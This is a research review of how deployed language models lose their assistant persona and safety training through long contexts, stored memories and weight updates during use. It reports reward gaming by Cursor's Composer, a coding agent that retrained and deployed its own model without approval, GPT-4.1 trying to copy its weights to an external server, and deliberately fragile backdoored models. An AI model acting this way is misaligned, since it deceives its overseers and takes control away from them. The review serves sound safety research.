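Developers train chatbots to act as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Persona drift is movement away from that character as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an early result by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

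*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Other models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The researchers used the models' activations to measure how close each reply was to the usual assistant. The models stayed close to it when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one test conversation, a user who believed they were discovering a new kind of mind said their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

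Conversation length may matter less than these examples suggest. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So a model may drift mainly because the conversation has moved to a different subject. Drift can also reverse. In another conversation, a role-playing prompt got Qwen to give unethical advice on insider trading. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its usual persona and refused a request about fake passports in half of the attempts.

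That study used simulated users, which is a weakness. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models each conversation up to a message from the user, then had another model judge the reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

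Models might repeat behaviour from earlier replies in a transcript, so the researchers adjusted for how often those replies showed each behaviour. Every 100 extra messages still raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or on actively facilitating harm. However, most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing conversations they might never have reached themselves.

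A delusional context can also make models more careful. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that when users showed mild distress, adding delusions raised the odds that a model would intervene by 62% across the models tested. In smaller open models, though, delusions suppressed interventions.

Long coding sessions also change how models behave, though they seem less risky. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions. At several points in each one, they copied the context, asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best, and discarded the copy. In a new conversation, a model usually answers that it has no preferences. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length.

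On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower with the real context than with filler. Across the full set of sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software summarises earlier work to save space, had almost no effect. In a September extension with newer models, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

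These scores should be read with caution because they depend on the judge. The main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, but scores from judges in different model families differed even in the direction of the change. Real sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the drift did not come from anything particular in a session's history. Some of the changes, such as a model saying it likes Python, are not dangerous. But some models also ignored an instruction to output a single command with no introduction, which could break software that relies on the format.

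### Broad misbehaviour from a few examples

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the context can have the same effect without any change to the weights.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way bad advice is presented in the context changes its effect on a model. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them about other subjects. The advice appeared either as the assistant's earlier answers or in documents for the model to consult. Misaligned answers were 30.0 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as earlier answers, and 31.6 points more common when the advice was about extreme sports instead. With documents,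 the rate stayed below 1%. In the version with earlier answers, the model told a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support.

The model gave misaligned answers only when its context included both harmful content and a cue to continue it. When the researchers asked it to continue the style of the harmful documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request with safe documents produced none. Agent software often puts a model's past work back into its context as something to continue, so a record of one bad episode in a saved history could affect the model's behaviour more than the same text in a retrieved article.

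Other models were much less affected. In Grok 4.1, the gap with financial advice was 10.9 points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, and a set of smaller open models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples. A simple defence also worked on Gemini, using a system message that labelled the examples as untrusted evidence. Without the message, two kinds of prompt that urged the model to follow the bad examples produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. With it, the model gave no misaligned answers in 105 attempts under each condition. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

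### Refusals at long context lengths

Extra text might weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks from a standard benchmark and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the time without padding and much less at 200,000 tokens. The paper's abstract puts the lower rate at about 10%, but its results section puts it at half the original rate.

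Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, but at 200,000 tokens it also failed every harmless task. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that some refusals were unrelated to safety training. The padding seems to have impaired the models' general ability as much as it changed their safety behaviour. Evaluators who measure refusals in long contexts should therefore also check whether the model can still do the task.

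### Memories carried into later sessions

*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models for sycophancy on 200 requests, with and without stored memories about the user. Sycophantic failures fell substantially without the memories, but about 30% of answers still failed. The judge could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have marked some answers as sycophantic when they agreed with the user only by coincidence. That would make the effect of memory look smaller than it was.

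*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes how a memory can change a model's behaviour. The system saves a user's opinion in one session, then retrieves it during a later task where it should not influence the answer. The benchmark compares memory systems with using no memory and with putting the full history in the context. This can show whether a memory system adds errors of its own, for example by saving a conclusion without the doubts expressed about it.

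Losing stored text can also change behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) discusses a fault users reported in several agent programs, in which resuming a saved session dropped the standing instructions that defined the agent's role. The agent's identity then depended on whatever happened next in the conversation. Even if a developer had tested those instructions thoroughly, agents could still run without them.

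A model that sycophantically repeats a user's stored opinions about nutrition may still refuse to write malware, so these results on sycophancy only partly address the concern that months of notes could weaken safety training.

### Context as evidence about the model's role

Eight pieces of bad financial advice in a prompt can affect a model's answer about loneliness. One possible explanation, which extends the Bayesian account of in-context learning, is that the prompt is also evidence about which character the model is supposed to play. If the assistant has been reckless so far, a reckless character becomes more likely, and that character would give reckless advice on other subjects too.

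Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. Let P be the probability that the model acts as a particular persona after N examples of that persona's behaviour. Then

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + γN^(1−α)

The number b represents how likely the persona is before any examples, and it is strongly negative for behaviour that safety training suppresses. γ sets how much the examples count. Because α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

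Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the right-hand side is −6 + √N.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The log odds rise steadily with √N, but the probability hardly moves at first, rises quickly around the crossover at 36 examples, and then levels off. An evaluator who tried four examples would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was robust. Stronger safety training could make b more negative, but that alone would only delay the change. With b at −12, the crossover would come at 144 examples. Attackers can exploit this by filling a long context with material that makes harmful compliance look normal.

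Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of answers that fitted personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, which in their account changes b. The formula's predictions for steering strengths they had left out when fitting it correlated with the model's actual answers at 0.98, but this doesn't show that they could predict the crossover in a model they had never tested. They found similar patterns in two other small models.

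The account only partly fits the results from larger models. It helps explain why Gemini copied advice that appeared as its own past behaviour but not the same advice in documents, since only the first is evidence about its role, though Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would predict much the same. The formula predicts that misbehaviour rises steadily with more examples, but Gemini's was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer contexts as it refused more often. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice also becomes evidence that someone is attacking the model, which a formula with only two possible personas can't represent.

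The formula also assumes that every example supports the same behaviour, as in the experiments. Months of real use would contain mostly ordinary requests, and each ordinary answer would be evidence for the assistant's usual behaviour. That may be why a few how-to questions were enough to restore it in Qwen.

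## Whether updating the weights weakens safety training

Several experiments from 2026 compared models that trained on a text with copies that only read it, to test whether weight updates add to the effects of context. Most used small open models.

### Training on a prompt before answering it

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. In the condition closest to ordinary use, the request contains no trick and nobody supplies extra training material. The model takes between one and ten gradient steps on the plain text of the request, using the usual text-prediction loss, and then answers with its new weights. The system restores the original weights before the next request. For comparison, a frozen copy of the model answers the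 same request.

Each model answers every request ten times, and a judge model decides whether each answer does what the request asked. The main score is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in ten tries. Antonelli and colleagues prefer this score because they count even one harmful answer as a safety failure. The score makes rare failures look more common. If every answer to a request has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

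This score, averaged over the seven models, rose from 4% without updates to 17% with them. The share of individual answers that were harmful rose from 1.2% to 8.0%. The table gives the first measure for each model, with updates that changed only a low-rank adapter.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
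| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |

The 17% is the average of the seven models' worst results after updating. At any single number of steps, the average was between 6% and 13%. Taking the worst of four results also inflates the score slightly by chance, because one request changes a model's score by 2 points and each frozen model had only one result.

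In the three smaller Qwen models, harmful answers increased most after one training step, and most of that increase had gone by the fifth. Further training may have garbled some answers, and the researchers count garbled answers as safe. Whatever the reason, an overseer can't assume that the smallest update is the safest.

Updating the weights barely changed the scores of the two largest models. Qwen3 32B stayed at or below its original 2%, and Llama 3 70B went from two requests out of 50 to at most four. On another benchmark with 100 requests, the average rose from about 5% to 23%, but neither of these two models gained more than 1 point. However, the researchers reused training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them for the large ones, which may explain some of this resistance.

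The damage was also uneven within a model. One step broke Qwen2.5 7B's refusals on some requests but left them mostly intact on others. After that step, 17.8% of its answers were harmful. If these had been spread evenly over the requests, about 86% of requests would have received at least one harmful answer in ten tries, but only 38% did.

Antonelli and colleagues also tested the models on 100 harmless requests about related subjects, such as the chemistry of household products. Llama 3 8B refused 30.0% of these without updates and 10.2% after two steps. Users would welcome that change, and it suggests that the model had become less likely to refuse requests in general. Qwen2.5 7B doesn't fit this explanation, because the single step that made it answer so many harmful requests also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 2.4% to 6.8%. It seems to have become worse at telling the two apart.

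### Garbled answers that look harmful

A model that trains on a single short text can overfit to it and then repeat the prompt or produce nonsense. If the nonsense begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", a judge model may classify it as a harmful answer.

Antonelli and colleagues tested how often their judge mistook garbled answers for harmful ones. They took 300 answers that people had already labelled and added 50 garbled ones from their own experiments. The judge had been right about 91% of the original answers, but it marked all 50 garbled ones as harmful, which lowered its accuracy to 78%.

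They describe this as overestimating attack success by up to 13 points. But the size of the drop in the judge's accuracy depends on how many garbled answers they added, and adding 100 that fooled the judge would have cut its accuracy to 68%. The figure is therefore good evidence that the judge is easy to fool, but a poor guide to how much garbled text would inflate the score in a given experiment.

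The results in the table already account for this problem. Another model checks whether each answer is meaningful, and the researchers count an answer as harmful only if it is meaningful and fails the safety check. Without a check for meaning, researchers could easily mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. With the best version of the meaning check, accuracy on the enlarged set was 92.3%.

### What the model learns from

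Antonelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model during use is enough by itself to erode its safety training. The plain-prompt experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because every prompt the models trained on was a harmful request, even though they saw no harmful answers. A better test would train the model on something unrelated, such as a recipe, before asking the harmful question.

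In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models whose weights were updated during a session complied with harmful requests more often than frozen models given the same queries, by 13 percentage points on average. Most of the gap disappeared when the models learned from unrelated or benign text instead. The text a model learns from therefore seems to matter more than whether it learns at all.

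After training on text chosen to weaken refusals, models of every size gave at least one harmful answer to most requests (95% on average). Models that only read the text did so for 11% of requests. This is the clearest evidence so far that training on a text can weaken refusals much more than reading it does. The difference for ordinary text is smaller and much less certain.

### Rewarding a model's own habits

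Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, so it could also affect refusals. If the prompt is a harmful request, the most common answer could be a refusal or a set of instructions.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether updating the weights weakens safety training in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models only on competition mathematics, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to three sets of adversarial requests. The rate changed by 6 points or less in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. A model trained this way only on mathematics probably keeps most of its safety training.

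The researchers then mixed in about six harmful requests for every ten mathematics problems and tested the models on other harmful requests of the same kind. They conclude that the method amplifies the model's initial tendency, making a mostly safe model safer and a mostly unsafe one more dangerous.

The evidence that training makes mostly safe models safer is fairly strong. Harmful answers became rarer in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and in one of them a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 36% to 2%. The evidence that training makes mostly harmful models more harmful is thin. Only three comparisons started with a majority of harmful answers. The harmful rate rose from 82% to 94% in one, but fell from 90% to 88% in another and from 74% to zero in the third. If training simply strengthened whichever kind of answer was more common, the rate should have risen in all three.

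Khattar and colleagues trace the imbalance to how their program counts votes. An open-ended answer has no final number to compare, so the program treats the last token of each attempt as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful answers vary more. If 20 of 64 attempts are refusals ending in the same word, and no more than five of the 44 harmful answers share an ending, the refusals win the vote with less than a third of the attempts. This could explain how a model went from 74% to zero. A program that sorted whole answers into "refused" and "complied" would have rewarded the 44 harmful ones, so a small choice in the software could determine whether a model becomes safer or more dangerous.

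More worryingly, when Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with 50 harmless instructions from a public dataset, all five models gave harmful answers more often to one set of adversarial requests. The increases ranged from 2 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (1% to 3%) to 16 points for the 3-billion-parameter one (4% to 20%). Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general, which made the models more willing to follow harmful ones too. That is plausible, but the training used a vote on last tokens, which rewards attempts for agreeing with each other whether or not they follow the instruction well.

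The same training made the models worse at mathematics. Practice on mathematics alone raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 22.0% to 31.5%, but practice that also included the harmless instructions lowered it from 22.0% to 16.9%. In the runs with harmful requests, some models fell back on stock phrases, including one that often declared the answer to be 0. The training did not penalize the models for moving away from their original versions. Such a penalty might have reduced both the harmful answers and the loss of accuracy.

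### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

Khattar and colleagues point out that their result with ordinary instructions agrees with a 2023 finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a model can weaken its safety training even when the data is harmless and the user means no harm.

One reason to expect weight updates to weaken safety training is that nearly every example in an ordinary instruction dataset shows a request followed by help. Each gradient step makes helping a little more likely, and hardly any make refusing more likely. As in the one-weight example, the habit of helping can spread to requests that the model used to refuse.

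Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson found in 2024 that some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training far more than others, especially those that resemble harmful examples in the model's internal representations or in the gradients they produce. A person who reads the training data and finds nothing objectionable could therefore still miss the most damaging examples.

Later work has shown that the effect needs little data. Among the studies that Antonelli and colleagues review, Zhixin Xie, Xurui Song and Jun Luo (2025) removed models' safety training with ten harmless examples, and Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can also get past defences that work on individual tokens. Both groups were designing attacks, so ten examples from ordinary use would probably weaken safety training much less.

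In these experiments, somebody sets up a fine-tuning run and finishes it, which is not adaptation during use in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sense. But a system that keeps learning from its users' work would train on similar material. If a coding assistant learns mostly from suggestions that people accept, its training data will contain very few refusals. The developer would have to add some back or protect the model's refusal behavior another way.

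### A coding agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent decided to train the model, rather than a person, as in the fine-tuning experiments. In Irregular's setup, separate instances of the same open-weight model ran the coding agent and an application that the agent was supposed to maintain.

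The application translated plain-language requests, such as adding a column to a table, into an invented query language called kelp. The application initially scored 0% on test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They said nothing about training or replacing the model. The agent could edit the application's code, and it also had the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new version.

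The agent concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, so it fine-tuned the model and deployed the new version. That version then ran both the application and all future instances of the agent, including any that would make later repairs.

Irregular found that models were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself had an obvious fix. Capable models came up with the idea even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, though they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. An invented language that the model had never seen also gives an agent a better reason to train than most bugs in ordinary software do.

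The researchers also looked at what else such an update could change. In one demonstration, a modified model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

This is a different danger from a model that slowly drifts as it learns from its users. The agent made one large change, for a sensible engineering reason, without human approval. A company can prevent this fairly easily by not giving its maintenance agents permission to deploy new weights. But a company that runs its own open model may not consider that a bug fix could change the weights.

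### Products trained on live user interactions

At least one company already retrains its models on live use several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first did this with Tab, a model that suggests edits as the user types. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

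Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. The system then adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five new versions a day.

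In a comparison of versions among users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are small, but they add up if each cycle brings a few more.

Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted behaviours. One involved the tool calls Composer uses to read files and run commands. The training system originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

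The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Any single question could look reasonable, because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is unclear. But the developers noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses containing edits kept falling, and they changed the reward.

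Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and respond badly when it isn't. This is a good argument about broken tool calls, but it is much weaker for requests that harm somebody else, because the victims give no feedback.

The account of Composer covers the quality of coding help and does not discuss refusals. It does list a drop in dissatisfied messages among the improvements. If those messages also feed into the reward, the Oxford initiative's concern that complaints could weaken refusals would apply to Composer, even if every product measure improved. Nothing in the account suggests that this has happened. The tests before each release could catch it if they include harmful requests.

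Cursor's releases fall between version updates and adaptation during use, like the earlier example of a model that retrains every night. The training data comes from whatever people do that day, and nobody could examine the model closely in the few hours before the next version replaces it. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to test.

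### From small open models to frontier systems

The experiments on refusals mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, several of them from 2024. Frontier models are far more capable and have had much more safety training. The results for larger models are mildly reassuring about ordinary updates. Besides the two large models that barely changed, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS gave no harmful answers after either five or ten steps when Antonelli and colleagues trained it on plain prompts through a commercial fine-tuning service. But Qwen3 8B also gave none after training through that service, although one step had weakened it when the researchers did the training themselves, so the training settings may matter as much as the model's size.

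A more capable model is not always harder to change. For *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, researchers fine-tuned several models to claim to be artificial general intelligence, then gave them tools and observed their behaviour. The fine-tuning clearly changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which in one case tried to copy its own weights to an external server, something the control version never attempted. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved badly more often overall, but so did their control versions, so the fine-tuning seemed to make less difference. Perhaps GPT-4.1 changed more because it behaved better to begin with. If so, fine-tuning could also cause a large change in a frontier model that starts with very reliable refusals.

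Frontier developers also have protections that these experiments leave out. They often run separate classifiers, which don't change when the main model is updated. They can also repeat their refusal tests before each release and discard a version that does badly. Someone who downloads an open model and lets it learn from daily work may have neither protection. For now, self-hosted systems are probably more likely than the leading commercial ones to lose refusals without anyone noticing.

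The small-model results show that a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even with no harmful answers in its training data, and that training on ordinary instructions can be enough. This gives frontier developers a reason to check their own models. The results are a poor guide to how much refusals would decline in a frontier model after months of mixed use, because no experiment has followed one for that long. A company such as Cursor could learn a good deal by giving the same harmful requests to a few hundred successive checkpoints from its archive and plotting how often each one refuses.

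## Whether tests before release can vouch for a model that will change

There is a proof that black-box evaluation, the most common kind of testing, can't settle before release whether a model will be safe after its weights are updated by learning from users, however thorough the testing. Black-box evaluation means giving a model inputs and examining its outputs without looking at its weights, as most benchmarks and red-teaming exercises do.

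### Two definitions of alignment

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, start with a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply, such as a request for help with making a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair:

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

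The other definition concerns the same model after one gradient step on a set of training examples V. The model's alignment is robust to V if it still produces no forbidden pair after a step of any size. Every robust model is also statically aligned, because a step of size zero changes nothing. The proof fixes a step size in advance and then shows that some model fails at that size, so it doesn't rely on the fact that a large enough step can ruin any model.

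Bakman and colleagues prove two results, which hold for almost any choice of O and V. One is that a statically aligned model is not necessarily robust, and that no black-box evaluation can certify that it is, even with unlimited queries. This holds even if V is completely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

The other result is that the number of forbidden pairs a single step can bring out grows in proportion to the width of the network's hidden layer (the number of units between its last two weight matrices). The proof's simplified network can hide roughly one forbidden pair per unit, so a layer 4,096 units wide could hide about 4,000.

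### Same answers, different gradients

The proof works because two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input and two weights, and computes f = w₂ · w₁ · x. Its output equals its input if both weights are 1, and also if w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Nobody could tell these two networks apart by giving them inputs and comparing their outputs.

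Now train both on a single example, with x = 1, a target of 0, a loss of ½f² and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss is f · w₂ with respect to w₁, and f · w₁ with respect to w₂. How far each weight moves therefore depends on the size of the other.

| Network | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 1 | w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 0.9 | 0.81 |
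| Unbalanced | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 | 1 | w₁ = 9.99, w₂ = −0.9 | −8.99 |

The balanced network moves a little towards the target, while the unbalanced one goes far past it. Someone who wanted a particular wrong answer could choose weights that produce it. If w₁ = k and w₂ = 1/k, the output after one step is 1.01 − 0.1(k² + 1/k²), so setting k to about 7.75 gives −5.

This network is too small to reach every value, since no choice of k gives more than 0.81. The general proof uses matrices instead of single weights. It replaces the product W₂W₁ at the end of the network with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), where A is an invertible matrix. A and A⁻¹ cancel, so every answer stays the same, but the gradients depend on A. With at least two hidden units, Bakman and colleagues can choose A so that one step on V produces any output they like for a forbidden input, even one not in V. A wider layer gives A more entries,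 so they can control more forbidden pairs at once.

The proof covers only updates to the last two weight matrices of a simple network that approximates the original model. A language model is more complicated, but it also contains products of matrices. For example, the low-rank adapters described earlier affect the model only through the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying one of these matrices by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves every answer unchanged but changes how the adapter learns.

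### Deliberately fragile language models

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Before any update, these versions did about as well as the originals on tests of safety, honesty and privacy. The researchers then updated them with one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They repeated the experiment with other data, including Dolly (another instruction collection) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

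The table shows the results for the fragile versions of Llama. The private facts, which the model was supposed to have forgotten, are about fictional authors.

| Data for the single step | Harmful requests answered safely | Trivia questions answered correctly | Score on private facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| The original 32 Alpaca examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
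| Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The ordinary Llama model changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of these measures. The fragile version became less accurate on trivia because it had started to lie. In a shorter summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues report that such failures persist over hundreds of update steps.

With an update step one-tenth as large, the researchers could not build a convincing fragile model, because their attempts already gave many unsafe answers before the update. To measure how much hidden behaviour a model could hold, they made it memorise random sequences that would appear only after an update step. The number of sequences it could hold grew roughly in proportion to the rank of its adapter, as the theorem predicts.

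An evaluator could try to catch such a model by running a trial update and testing the result. But a trial on GSM8K would have missed the problem, since the fragile model still answered 92.3% of harmful requests safely afterwards. A trial update is informative only if its data resembles the data the model will learn from in use, and the developer may not know in advance what that will be.

### Could this happen by accident?

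The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether it does, and their unmodified models barely changed. In the two-weight example, someone had to choose k to get −5. After an update, an accidental imbalance in a language model would be far more likely to produce nonsense than working bomb instructions that the model had never given before.

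A weakened refusal is easier to explain, because a model that refuses to give dangerous information often still has it. The previous section described cases where ordinary updates made refusals less reliable without anyone hiding a flaw on purpose, and those cases already show that updates can be risky. The theorem shows that a malicious supplier could also publish a model that passes every test and turns harmful when a customer fine-tunes it.

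Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that their fragile language models do not behave exactly like the originals, so a broad enough test might expose them. They reply that the builder can train such a model to pass any given benchmark. Their reply is convincing for public benchmarks, but it would be much harder to prepare a model for tests that the evaluator keeps secret.

The theorem also does not rule out testing a model after it has learned. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. An evaluator who can run the product with learning switched on, and reset it afterwards, can observe that behaviour directly.

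Adaptation through context is different in principle, because a conversation or notes file is part of the input and a black-box evaluator can include it in a test. But there are too many possible contexts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible contexts 100 tokens long, and a real session can be thousands of times longer.

### Testing a system while it learns

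Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time in "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", environments where many copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions. For the coding assistant, an evaluator might create 1,000 simulated software teams and give each its own copy for the equivalent of six months.

Some inputs would follow a script, so that evaluators could compare conditions or try an attack. Others would come from simulated users who react to what the system does, because an assistant's answers affect what people ask next. An agent could also choose some of its own tasks. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's reflections on its own work.

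The sandbox would pause learning at regular intervals and run ordinary tests of capabilities and safety. The evaluator could then use each copy's series of results to see how often refusals weakened and what kind of use came before the weakening.

Pausing learning would put a model such as TTT-E2E in a condition it was not trained for. Evaluators could instead copy the system's full state, test the copy with learning on, and then discard the copy, much as Ding and colleagues did with the contexts of coding sessions.

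The sandbox records could also train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts later test results from the system's current state and upcoming interactions. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that if it gives each of 100 copies a 10% chance of losing its refusals within a month, about ten do. A developer could then pause learning for a user's copy before anything went wrong. The monitor would only need to learn which states and experiences tend to come before trouble, without explaining what was happening inside the model.

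Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the formula from Bigelow and colleagues as an early example of such forecasting, though a monitor for a real product would have to handle much more varied experiences.

Tests of learning systems exist, but most measure improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a sequence of related problems, such as questions answered by querying a database, and rewards it for using earlier experience. Some versions change the environment partway through, so the system has to adapt again. The benchmark allows any method of learning, so it is useful for comparing systems that learn by keeping notes with systems that learn by updating their weights. To serve as a safety test, it would also need to measure behavior such as refusals throughout the sequence.

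Evaluators can only track behaviour they think to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality also made it talk about goblins more often. Probably no one had a test for this. Harmful side effects could be just as unexpected, so evaluators would need to read samples of ordinary output as well as check scores.

### Small differences and multiple end states

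Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system they don't, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. Forecasters understand the physics well but still can't predict rain a month ahead.

Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubled with every session. A difference of one part in a million would grow about a millionfold in 20 sessions, making it as large as the quantity being measured. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast of the assistant's behavior by only ten sessions. Nobody has shown that language models behave like this over months of use, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible because memory systems and weight updates are highly non-linear.

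A system may also have several attractors, which are states it tends to settle into and stay in. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. If every copy in the sandbox settles into a harmless state, the evaluator may never discover that a harmful one exists.

Test-time reinforcement learning with majority voting gives a simple example of both problems. If a question has two possible answers and a model is right 55% of the time, the vote will usually reward the correct answer, which makes the model right more often, until it is nearly always right. A copy that starts only slightly lower, at 45%, will probably go the other way and end up nearly always wrong.

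The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Qwen returned to its usual persona after a few ordinary questions, which suggests that the effects of earlier conversation often fade. That would make forecasting easier. But the stuck agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments look very much like systems caught in an attractor.

Sandbox tests can reveal a harmful end state in a single run, but they can't prove that none exists, however many runs go well. Attackers make this problem worse because they can search for unusual inputs that push a system into a state the tests never reached, and the system might stay in that state long after the attack ends.

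### Objections and costs

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that critics may be right that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states, but reply that only experiments can settle the question and that the sandboxes would provide the evidence. They want evaluators to start with today's context and memory features, and developers then to choose learning methods whose effects are easier to predict. Their argument is a good reason to start the research, but it leaves open whether the forecasts will ever be accurate enough to rely on.

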